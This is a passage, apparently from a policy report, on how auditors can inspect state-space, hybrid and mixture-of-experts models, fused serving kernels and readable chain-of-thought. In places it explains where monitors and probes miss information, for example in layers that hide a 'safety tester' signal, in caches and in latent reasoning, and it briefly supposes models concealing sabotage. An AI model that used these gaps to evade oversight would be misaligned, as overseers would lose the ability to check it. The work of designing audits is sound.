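These results do not show that auditors need a ledger. The ledger covers only the part of the routing decision that passes through the extra state, and the router also reads the ordinary stream. With enough training data, a probe on that stream predicted later routing slightly better than the extra state did (83.4% against 81.2% for SmolLM2, and 84.1% against 77.4% for Gemma). An existing attribution method, applied to ordinary expert models after training, also usefully ranked which earlier components influenced a routing choice. Its rankings correlated at 0.57 and 0.62 with the effects of removing those components. The ledger adds little overhead and is exact for what it covers, but requiring one would make developers adopt a new architecture for information that auditors can largely get without it.

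### Unrolling a state-space model

A state-space layer has no queries, keys or attention scores of the usual kind. It maintains a state *h*, and at each token *t* it performs two steps:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the layer's input for the token and *y*ₜ is its output. *A*ₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, *B*ₜ how to add the new input to it, and *C*ₜ how to compute the output from the updated state. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, these coefficients depend on the input, so the layer can keep information about some tokens longer than others.

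A state-space model's state stays the same size however long the text becomes. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) calculated that a one-billion-parameter transformer with 8,000 tokens of context needs a cache of 256 MiB, while its Mamba counterpart needs 13.4 MiB, about 95% less. They also found that hybrids, which mix the two kinds of layer, beat models built from one kind by up to 2.9% in accuracy. Jamba, Nemotron Nano 2, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Kimi Linear are all hybrids, so an auditor is likely to encounter these layers.

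Although the layer never computes attention, its equations imply a table of influences. Starting from an empty state, three tokens give

*h*₁ = *B*₁*x*₁

*h*₂ = *A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *B*₂*x*₂

*h*₃ = *A*₃*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *A*₃*B*₂*x*₂ + *B*₃*x*₃

Multiplying the last line by *C*₃ gives the third output as a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general, the weight of input *j* in output *t* is

*M*[*t*, *j*] = *C*ₜ*A*ₜ*A*ₜ₋₁…*A*ⱼ₊₁*B*ⱼ

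and the weight of a token in its own output is *C*ₜ*B*ₜ.

To see this with numbers, take a state that is a single number, with *A*₂ = 0.5 and *A*₃ = 0.8. Let *B* be 1, −1 and 2 for the three tokens, and *C* be 1, 2 and 1. The weight of the first token in the third output is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. The full table is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
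| Output 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 2 |

If the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, the table gives a third output of 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4.4. Running the layer step by step gives states of 3, 0.5 and 4.4, so the third output is the same.

An auditor can use the table to see which earlier inputs the layer drew on in this run, which is the main use of an attention pattern. But its entries can be negative and its rows do not sum to one, so the entries are not shares of a total. A tool that looks for heads placing "most of their attention" on one token would therefore have to define "most" differently.

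Researchers also can't change the entries one at a time. In a transformer, they can overwrite the attention score from one token to another without changing the other scores. In a state-space layer, changing *A*₂ alters the first token's influence on every output from the second onwards. For 1,000 tokens, fewer than 3,000 coefficients determine all 500,500 entries on and below the diagonal in the single-number layer above.

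The state also does not preserve its inputs. In the example, inputs of 3 and 1 leave a state of 0.5, and so do inputs of 1 and 0. Real states hold far more numbers, but their size is fixed, so they cannot keep every detail of an indefinitely long text. An auditor with only the final state cannot in general work out which words produced it. Someone with the text and the weights can rerun the model and compute the table.

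Mamba also applies a short convolution before the state update, making a weighted combination of each token with the few before it. The column for "token 3" therefore already contains information from earlier tokens.

TransformerLens computes such a table for Mamba-2, a later version of the design. The resources needed grow with the square of the text's length, and the documentation recommends texts of at most about 2,000 tokens. The table has 4 million entries per head at that length and would have 10 billion at 100,000 tokens, so a practical audit of a long document would have to compute only selected rows.

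### A state that erases

Many current hybrids use a different recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix *S* that stores values under keys. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives its update as

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ(*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)*S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

At each token, the layer fades the old state by a factor *α*, erases some of what the state held under the key *k*, and writes the new value *v* under that key. *I* is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the state unchanged. *β* sets how strongly the layer erases and writes. At later tokens, the layer reads the state with a query, as in attention.

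TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net* module provides a table of influences for this layer too, but labels it approximate because the model rescales queries and keys after the hooks read them. The formula behind the table also omits the erasing, though it includes the fading and the writing.

The approximate table can be badly wrong because it omits the erasing factor. Suppose a text first gives a meeting as Monday and later moves it to Friday, and the layer stores both days under the same key, with full write strength and no fading. The second write erases Monday completely, so a query for the meeting day returns only Friday. The approximate table would give Monday and Friday equal weight, and an auditor could conclude that outdated information influenced an answer when this layer had discarded it. Including the erasing factor in the product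 fixes this, and the factor can be computed from the hooked keys and write strengths (after the rescaling).

The Gated DeltaNet module has hooks for the queries, keys and values, the write strength, the decay and the layer's output. None of them exposes the state matrix, which an auditor would have to rebuild from the other values. In ordinary attention, `hook_q` reads the query just after the projection, but in a Gated DeltaNet layer it reads the query after a convolution has mixed in neighbouring tokens.

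Most of these hooks work only while the model processes a prompt. During generation, the library switches back to the original code, and only the layer's input and output remain available. An auditor who only needs to read values inside the layer can wait until the reply is finished, then submit the prompt and reply together as a new prompt so that the hooks run on every token. This doesn't work for tools that must intervene inside the layer during generation.

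Standard quality checks do not carry over to state-space models either. According to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026), these models lack the transformer-shaped hooks and weights that the library's verification assumes, so their adapters can skip the verification phases that need them and rely on separate tests. A regulator should therefore ask which checks an adapter has passed, not only whether it exists.

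### Do tools built for transformers still work?

All these recurrent designs still have a residual stream, so tools that need only the stream should transfer fairly well. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested this on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

In one experiment, the researchers trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size, BTLM, to answer questions wrongly when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard questions with Bob. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes fitted with logistic regression, a standard method, scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69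 on the transformer. With every probing method the researchers tried, probes did at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer.

A related detector, meant to flag Bob's prompts as unusual, did slightly worse on Mamba, at 0.79 against 0.84. Steering was also somewhat weaker in Mamba, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM. The researchers could also steer by adding a vector to the recurrent state, and in one demonstration this made RWKV tell a story in French. Steering the state and the stream together had less effect than the sum of the two separately, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

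These results suggest that probes can still work in models without attention, though the probing tests covered only one recurrent model, a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters. The study did not test circuit methods, which depend much more on attention components.

Tools that work on the state itself need redesigning. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream produces vectors, but a Gated DeltaNet layer writes a matrix, so Young trained an autoencoder that produces matrices of the same shape. To test it, Young removed one of the model's own writes, inserted the closest pattern the autoencoder had learned, and checked whether the final output was nearer to the original than if the write had only been deleted.

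| Model | Replacement beat deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% of 4,851 positions |
| Mamba-2-370M | 88.1% of 2,500 positions |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% of 600 positions |

Causing less disturbance than deletion is a modest standard. In the ninth layer of the smallest Qwen model, the median disturbance from a replacement was still 37% of that from a deletion, and in the first layer it was 73%. The method did no better than chance on a larger model from the same family, even though the autoencoder reconstructed that model's states more accurately. An autoencoder may therefore reconstruct the state well without isolating the individual writes.

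Steering through the state gave similarly mixed results. In the small Qwen model, writing a calculated pattern at three consecutive positions made target words appear in every continuation, up from a third. The same technique had no effect in Mamba-2. When Young repeated the dictionary training with a new random start, fewer than 1% of the learned patterns matched closely, so two auditors could get different dictionaries from the same model.

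At a larger scale, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes training sparse autoencoders on a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers and using them to build steering vectors. It concludes that the model computes its behavioural commitments while processing the prompt and carries them forward in the recurrent state. If this holds for other hybrids, a monitor that starts steering only when the reply begins may act too late.

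Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* that hybrids retain some ordinary attention, which gives the model periodic access to individual earlier tokens. In a 48-layer model with the common ratio of three other layers to each ordinary attention layer, only 12 layers would have true attention patterns. A circuit that runs through both kinds of layer would need two kinds of analysis.

The recurrent state has one advantage for oversight, which is that an auditor has only one place in each layer to look for information retained from the distant past. A transformer's cache grows with every token, so the auditor must search more and more entries. A recurrent layer stores this information in a single object of fixed size, although the contents overlap and are hard to separate.

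### When there is no single residual stream

In a standard transformer, the residual stream offers the same convenience across layers. The stream that enters layer 13 is the sum of the token's embedding, *e*, and the contributions of the first twelve layers, *f*₁ to *f*₁₂. Later layers receive the results of those twelve layers only through these sums, one for each token, so a researcher who studies the stream at that depth knows it contains any earlier result that later layers use.

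Some newer designs let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. The input to layer 13 then becomes

*a*₀*e* + *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₁₂*f*₁₂

where the weights *a* differ from layer to layer and from token to token. Suppose layer 3 detects that the user is a safety tester, layer 13 gives that output a weight of zero, and layer 20 gives it 0.9. A probe on the input to layer 13 would miss the information, though the model goes on to use it. Patching has the same problem, because overwriting layer 13's input leaves the original outputs available to every layer above it.

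An auditor can still record the information by saving all thirteen vectors instead of one, then train a probe on the whole set. The auditor can also intervene on *f*₃ directly. Some versions reduce the number of vectors by summing the layers within a block and having later layers select among blocks. Auditing these designs takes more data and larger probes, and auditors no longer have an obvious place to start.

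Other changes to the stream are milder. TransformerLens supports AltUp, a design that keeps a stack of parallel streams. The library's hooks let an auditor read or write either the whole stack or the currently active stream. Architects can also alter the stream to make models easier to interpret. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) splits it into one part that comes from the token itself and another that the context adds, which is meant to narrow the search for circuits.

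### Would a rule freeze today's transformer?

These examples support a serious objection to regulating architecture. A rule that listed the parts of a 2020s transformer would become outdated. It could forbid harmless improvements, and it might steer interpretability research towards methods that stop working when architectures change. Studying unfamiliar architectures now may produce methods that generalise better.

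A list of required parts can even exclude models that researchers already use. In a standard transformer block, attention updates the residual stream before the feed-forward layer reads it, so the stream has a midpoint value between the two. In the Pythia models, which interpretability researchers study widely, both parts read the same input, and TransformerLens omits the midpoint hook because no such value exists. A law that required access to that value would ban the Pythia models, even though they have helped make models more transparent.

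A drafter can answer much of this objection by specifying functions instead of parts. For example, a rule might require the developer to identify a complete set of values through which the lower half of the network affects the upper half, and to supply software that saves and reloads those values. An inspector can test this on any architecture by running one prompt and saving the values, then running a different prompt of the same length and loading the saved values at the same point. If the set is complete, the output must match the first prompt's output, up to rounding.

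For an ordinary transformer, a mixture-of-experts model or a hybrid, the set would be the residual stream of every token. For a model whose layers choose among the outputs of earlier layers, it would be all of those outputs. The same test works between tokens, where the set is the cache, recurrent state or both that the model carries from the prompt into its reply. Other functions could report which sub-networks ran and estimate how much each earlier token contributed to an output. Gao and colleagues define built-in interpretability by a similar criterion, which requires the interpretable components to lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the result.

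Functional wording also has weaknesses. A developer could pass the completeness test by handing over an enormous set of values that nobody can interpret, so a rule would also need to consider the set's size or whether standard tools work on it. "Estimate each token's contribution" is vague unless the rule specifies how accurate the estimate must be. A regulator also could not accept just any table a developer supplied, because some, like the Gated DeltaNet table, can count erased information at full weight. Still, a technical standard can address these problems and be revised, while a statute that names attention scores would have nothing to apply to in a model without attention.

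The table below compares each design with the interfaces of an ordinary transformer.

| Interface | Mixture-of-experts | State-space (Mamba) | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | Layers that choose among earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Survives | Survives | Survives | Vanishes as a single vector; a set of layer outputs replaces it |
| Queries, keys, values | Survive | Vanish; *C*, *B* and the inputs play similar roles | Survive, but recurrent layers mix in neighbouring tokens | Survive |
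| Attention scores and pattern | Survive | Vanish; an auditor can compute a table of influences | Survive in about one layer in four; elsewhere, a computed table | Survive |
| Feed-forward values | Change meaning: zero may mean that the expert did not run | Present only if the design adds feed-forward layers | Survive, unless the model also uses experts | Survive |
| Feed-forward output | Survives as a weighted sum over experts | Present only if the design adds feed-forward layers | Survives | Survives, but later layers can read it separately |
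| Scores for the next token | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| New objects to expose | Router scores, chosen experts, each expert's output | State; keep, write and read coefficients | State matrix, write strength, fading | Weights each layer gives to earlier outputs |

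## Checking fused kernels and serving software

An auditor may be unable to get attention scores even from a model with ordinary attention, because the software that serves it to users never stores them. Serving software gets much of its speed from not storing the intermediate values that hooks read.

### Why chips favour fused operations

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes one widely used GPU, the A100. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Another 20 MB or so of memory, next to the arithmetic units, is roughly ten times as fast. Arithmetic has sped up more than memory has, so memory speed limits most steps in a transformer.

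Suppose a program doubles every number in a large array and then adds one to each. If it runs these steps as two separate operations, it reads the array, writes the doubled numbers to main memory, reads them back and writes the result. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both steps and writes the result once, which halves the memory traffic. The doubled numbers never reach main memory, so a hook can't read them there.

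Attention gains a lot from fusion because its intermediate values take up far more space than its inputs and outputs. Each head compares every token with every other, so the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length. With 32,768 tokens, 32 heads and 2 bytes per number, the table for one layer takes

32,768 × 32,768 × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 69 GB

At this text length, one attention table nearly fills the memory of the largest A100. Standard attention makes two such tables, one of raw scores and one of weights, and writes and reads each once. At 2 terabytes a second, these four transfers take about 0.14 seconds per layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory and time needed.

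### Attention in tiles

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit in the fast memory. The softmax makes this difficult, since each weight depends on all the scores in its row. The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each query:

- *m*, the largest score so far
- *ℓ*, the sum of *e*^(score − *m*) over the keys so far
- *o*, the sum of the values so far, each multiplied by its *e*^(score − *m*)

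When a tile contains a new largest score, the kernel multiplies the old *ℓ* and *o* by *e*^(old *m* − new *m*) before adding the tile's contribution. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) explains that the method needs these rescaling factors because a single tile lacks information about the whole row.

For example, three keys might have scores of 0, 0 and 2 and values of 1, 3 and 10, with the first two keys in one tile. After that tile, *m* is 0, *ℓ* is 2 and *o* is 1 + 3 = 4. The second tile raises *m* to 2, so the kernel multiplies the old sums by *e*⁻², about 0.135. Adding the third key gives *ℓ* = 0.27 + 1 = 1.27 and *o* = 0.54 + 10 = 10.54. The output is *o*/*ℓ*, about 8.30. Ordinary attention assigns the keys weights of 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787 and produces the same output.

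Dao and colleagues prove that their fused kernel computes attention exactly. In their test on a medium-sized GPT-2, it did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. A developer who went back to standard attention would lose that speed.

Engineers are still rearranging the attention calculation. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that in some cases replaces the running maximum with a fixed number, so it doesn't have to correct earlier sums. The kernel is 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 on FlashAttention-4's own tests.

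### Recovering the table

FlashAttention leaves the model's weights and the function they define unchanged. The attention weight of any key is *e*^(*s* − *L*), where *s* is its score and *L* = *m* + log *ℓ* at the end of the row. In the example, *L* is about 2.24, and the first key's weight is *e*^(−2.24), or 0.107. Anyone with the query, the key and *L* can compute an attention weight that the kernel discarded. During training, FlashAttention saves the softmax statistics and uses them to recompute the table tile by tile when it needs gradients.

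An auditor can also run an audit copy in "eager" mode, in which the software performs one operation at a time and stores each result. The copy doesn't have to hold all 69 GB at once. One head's table takes about 2 GB, and one token's attention weights for all earlier tokens take about 2 MB across the 32 heads.

Interpretability libraries generally switch from fused kernels to eager mode when a user wants attention patterns. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, the reference page for its adapters, describes the two modes as mathematically equivalent, with small numerical differences. An auditor who only wants to read the attention weights can avoid these differences by recording queries and keys from the fused version and computing the weights separately. An auditor who wants to overwrite the weights needs a version of the model that stores them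 and uses the stored values.

Some hooks are missing because nobody has written them. TransformerLens has no separate query, key and value hooks for Apple's OpenELM, whose code fuses the three projections and varies the number of heads from layer to layer. In the nnterp paper, Dumas lists queries, keys, values, inner feed-forward values and router scores as future work.

An adapter can also change what the model computes. Some OLMo models limit the size of their queries, keys and values, and the TransformerLens adapter skips this step to avoid a software conflict. According to the documentation, the limits rarely take effect, but an auditor studying extreme inputs would still have to restore them.

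### Compiled graphs

Even when a value exists in main memory, a hook may not run. Starting each kernel from the CPU takes time, so serving software records the sequence of kernels once, as a CUDA graph, and the GPU replays it. The replay doesn't call ordinary hooks, which are Python functions that run on the CPU. The vLLM example in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) therefore turns CUDA graphs off.

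Turning graphs off slows inference considerably, but hooks can work inside a graph if developers write them as GPU operations. Blum and colleagues' OrigaMI compiles its tools into the graph. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* presents DMI-Lib, which copies each value into a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves it out while the model continues running. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's existing feature for extracting hidden states.

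| Test | Slower tools | Faster tool |
|---|---|---|
| Steering one layer (Blum and colleagues) | TransformerLens 443%, NNsight 154% | OrigaMI 1.2% |
| Exporting seven values from every layer (DMI-Lib's developers) | NNsight 54–71%, PyTorch hooks 34–60% | DMI-Lib 0.4–6.8% |
| Exporting values while reading prompts (ProjectDMX) | vLLM's built-in extraction 20–42% | DMI-Lib 2–14% |

The percentages are slowdowns and can't be compared between rows. Blum and colleagues measured the extra time per token relative to vLLM, while the second test used Hugging Face's library, which is slower than vLLM, as its baseline. In every row, the developers of the faster tool ran the test.

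*vLLM-Lens*, which announces a plug-in for reading and steering the residual stream, reports a slowdown of about 20% when extracting one layer's activations for every token. The plug-in was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version at the time. A newer NNsight version, still in development, matched its speed on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

The slowdown also depends on what a tool does with the values. Across nine tools and four models, OrigaMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%, and running six tools at once reduced it by 9.7%. Sparse autoencoders reduce throughput more because they add large matrix multiplications. Running them on five layers reduced it by up to 29.9%.

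Moving data off the GPU is another limit. DMI-Lib added 13% to 32% overhead when it exported a small set of values while the model read prompts, and 575% to 726% with all 325 hooks on, including attention patterns. A probe that runs on the GPU avoids this problem because only its score, a few bytes per request, has to leave the chip. A rule for live monitoring should therefore require that a tool can run next to the model, which adds much less overhead than exporting every activation.

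For attention weights, OrigaMI uses FlashInspect, the FlashAttention variant mentioned earlier, which keeps only weights above a threshold. Each row sums to one, so a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 entries per row, however long the text. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores. But if a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.001, which is below the threshold, so the tool reports none of them.

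### Other fused operations

Serving software fuses operations outside attention too. A hook placed between two fused steps forces the software to write out the value in between, which can slow the model and slightly change its output. DMI-Lib's developers tested this on a small Qwen3 model in vLLM. Hooks on the residual stream, the feed-forward layer and the final scores left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit, because the hook rounds a number that the fused version would keep at higher precision. Attention scores and patterns were unavailable.

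Losing an important fusion can slow a model considerably. When Qwen 3.5's unusual normalization blocked one fusion, vLLM's engineers found that combining results across chips took about half the time spent generating replies.

In mixture-of-experts models, the libraries often store all the experts' weights in one large array and process them together. According to TransformerLens, this is true of OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models, which have 128. Because the experts aren't separate software objects, an auditor can't attach an ordinary hook to each one and has to compute their outputs separately, as described earlier.

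The router's choices are easy to record in production. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for reinforcement learning, describes a serving engine that returns the experts the router chose along with the text. For a 32,000-token sequence in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token, this record takes about 60 MB.

### Quantization, many chips and caches

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Hooks still work on quantized models. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on an 8-bit version of GLM 5, a model with 745 billion parameters, but doesn't report how much the probes slowed it down. If users get a quantized model, an auditor who loads the original 16-bit weights is studying a slightly different one. An audit copy should use the same rounded weights and the same rules for rounding activations as the version users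 get.

Large models run on many chips at once, so reading their activations takes more work, but it is still possible. Developers can put different layers on different chips, or split each layer so that every chip holds some of the heads and part of the feed-forward layer. In a split layer, the chips add their results at the end, so each has the full residual stream. *vLLM-Lens* reads the stream from one chip and applies steering on all of them. It ran probes on a trillion-parameter model this way. A hook inside a split layer gets only a fragment of the activations, so DMI-Lib labels each fragment with its position and joins them later. Its overhead on up to four chips was 1.7% to 3.3%. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also captures activations during a normal run on several chips.

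Caches are a bigger problem. When a request begins with text the server has already processed, such as standard instructions or earlier turns of a conversation, prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values and skips those tokens, so a hook gets no activations for them. The main test run in *Miles v0.1*, which trained an agent on multi-turn terminal tasks, had a cache hit rate of 96%. A monitor that started on a late turn would have missed most of the conversation.

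Turning the cache off would restore the activations, but the server would have to reprocess the whole history at every turn, which means about ten times as many tokens for a conversation of 20 equally long turns. A monitor can instead save its results with the cache. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for records of expert choices. Steering is harder because the cached keys and values contain the effects of any steering in the earlier request. OrigaMI can't yet apply different tools to requests that share a cached prefix.

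### When the copy's arithmetic differs

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change a sum. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number disappears in rounding. Adding the small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. Fused and eager kernels add numbers in different orders, so an audit copy with the same weights will produce slightly different activations.

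A deployed model may also give different replies to the same request. The AI company Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its explanation that services still vary because the number of users changes the size of the batches in which the server processes requests, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

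A tiny rounding difference can change a reply when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.4001 and another 0.3999, rounding can reverse their order, and everything after that token may differ. Longer replies contain more of these near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, always choosing the likeliest token. Across different computing set-ups, more than 90% of replies diverged in a common 16-bit format, compared with only 2.2% in 32-bit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware made 49% to 100% of replies diverge, depending on the model and test.

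An auditor can avoid most of this problem by having the copy read the original prompt and the recorded reply instead of generating a new reply. A near-tie between two tokens then can't change the text that follows, because each next token is already fixed. The record should contain the tokens themselves. *Miles v0.1* warns that converting tokens to text and back can split the text differently, and that some agent software drops earlier reasoning from the history.

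Routing in mixture-of-experts models is still a problem even with a recorded reply. In the earlier four-expert example, the third expert missed selection by 0.3, far more than a rounding difference. If it had missed by 0.0001, rounding might have made the copy run a different sub-network. Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems in one engine, then fed the same tokens to another engine with the same weights. About 10% of routing decisions selected different experts, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also reports that two engines can choose different experts for the same input, and that this widens the gap between their outputs.

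Ma and colleagues measured the effect on token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for the expert model and 0.00064 for a comparable model without experts. When the second engine reused the recorded expert choices, the expert model's divergence fell to 0.00075. Keeping a record of these choices would therefore make an audit copy of such a model about as faithful as a copy of a model without experts.

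These studies compare training engines, chips and number formats, not audit copies, and none measures how much a probe's score changes. In a model that doesn't route tokens to experts, a small rounding difference should matter little to a probe whose score is far from its threshold, or to a test that averages over thousands of prompts. Rounding differences matter more when a single borderline score decides a case, or when an auditor wants to know which expert processed a given token.

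Two engines can agree exactly, but so far only in narrow conditions. *Miles v0.1* describes two that give identical probabilities for every token the model wrote. Both use the same version of FlashAttention, avoid several other fused kernels, and use arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. This method slows generation and works for two small Qwen3 models that aren't mixture-of-experts models. An eager copy exposes the attention table, but its probabilities no longer match exactly.

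### Occasional audits and live monitoring

For an occasional audit, a copy is usually enough, because investigators can wait for the result when they rerun an incident, test the model on prepared prompts or trace a circuit. *vLLM-Lens* puts Hugging Face's library at roughly ten times slower than vLLM. At that rate, auditing one conversation in 10,000 would add about 0.1% to the computing time. The copy can also expose everything in the earlier list of hook points, including values that would take too many resources to collect from all users.

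Live monitoring needs access to the deployed model. A tool that stops harmful replies or steers the model has to act before the reply is finished, so an audit copy that reads the completed text is too late. Running the copy alongside every request would multiply computing costs, and the tool would still need a way to intervene in the deployed model.

But a live monitor can work with far fewer hooks. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that eight hook locations in each layer were enough for all of them. Of the ten representative methods they list, six use only the output of the feed-forward layer, and only one needs attention scores. A requirement for production access could start with the residual stream and, in mixture-of-experts models, the router's choices, while an audit copy covers the rest. To make that copy useful later, the developer would also have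 to keep the tokens, the rounded weights and the software version for each conversation that might need investigation. Whoever verifies compliance would need to check separately that the copy matches the deployed model.

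## Checking whether reasoning still passes through readable text

An audit copy can recover numbers that fast software discards, but not sentences that the model never wrote, so only the architecture can keep a model's reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies, describes readable reasoning as a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

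### Why a transformer has to write

In a standard transformer, information can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the written token, which can carry very little. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 entries carries at most 17 bits, while a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits.

Between two tokens, a model can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a network can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Other tasks have no known shortcut. One example starts with 3 and repeatedly squares it, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, which gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. If 77 is replaced with a large enough number, nobody knows how to reach the thousandth result much faster than by working through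 the earlier ones, unless they know that number's factors. A model that could do 50 squarings in a single pass would have to write down at least 19 intermediate results to reach the thousandth.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, connect this intuition to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Under widely believed conjectures, there are some planning problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently but no network of limited depth can solve. These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so an auditor cannot use them to determine whether hiding a particular act of sabotage takes more steps than a particular model can perform without writing them out.

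Experiments support the general idea. Arav Dhoot, a research fellow, gave eleven models questions with hints about the answer. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but they wrote out the steps when using a hint required real computation.

### Designs that let a model write less

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs its layers more than once before producing a token. The output of the last layer goes back into the first as a vector, so the model does more computation without writing any text. Running 60 layers twice allows about as much sequential work as an ordinary 120-layer model, with half the weights. The developer can also raise the number of loops, and some designs vary it from token to token, so an auditor needs to know the largest number the service uses.

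Continuous latent reasoning removes the written step. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final vector back in place of the next token's embedding. The model can repeat this for many steps and return to text only for the answer. Some related methods feed back a weighted mixture of several tokens' embeddings. Others teach the model a set of new symbols, which are discrete like words but have no assigned meaning, so a person learns nothing from reading them.

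Text diffusion models start with a whole passage of masked or noisy text and improve every position over a series of steps. Oversight depends on what the model passes from one step to the next. According to Redwood Research, the models LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens, so a person could read every intermediate draft. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors, which can carry reasoning that the draft omits. Redwood expects even the readable drafts to be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because the model changes text all over the passage at each step. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode, though Redwood doubts such methods will fully replace readable reasoning.

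### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a single measure for comparing all these designs. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, or gates, each taking at most two numbers, and mark the points where the computation passes through something readable, such as a token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids those points, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size because a huge lookup table could otherwise compute anything in very few steps.

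For example, a small network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a non-linear function (1 step). Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products in pairs (2 steps). The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, regardless of how many operations run at the same time within each step.

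Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so researchers describe one that works and use its depth as an upper bound. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also released software that computes these bounds automatically, and used it to show that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

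The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point being checked, or asking what training optimised that point for. Training on human writing makes a model more likely to use words as people do, and heavy training for other goals weakens that effect.

### Redwood's version

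Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second approach into a definition that a developer can apply before training begins. A point counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there, by imitating text, code, images or similar data.
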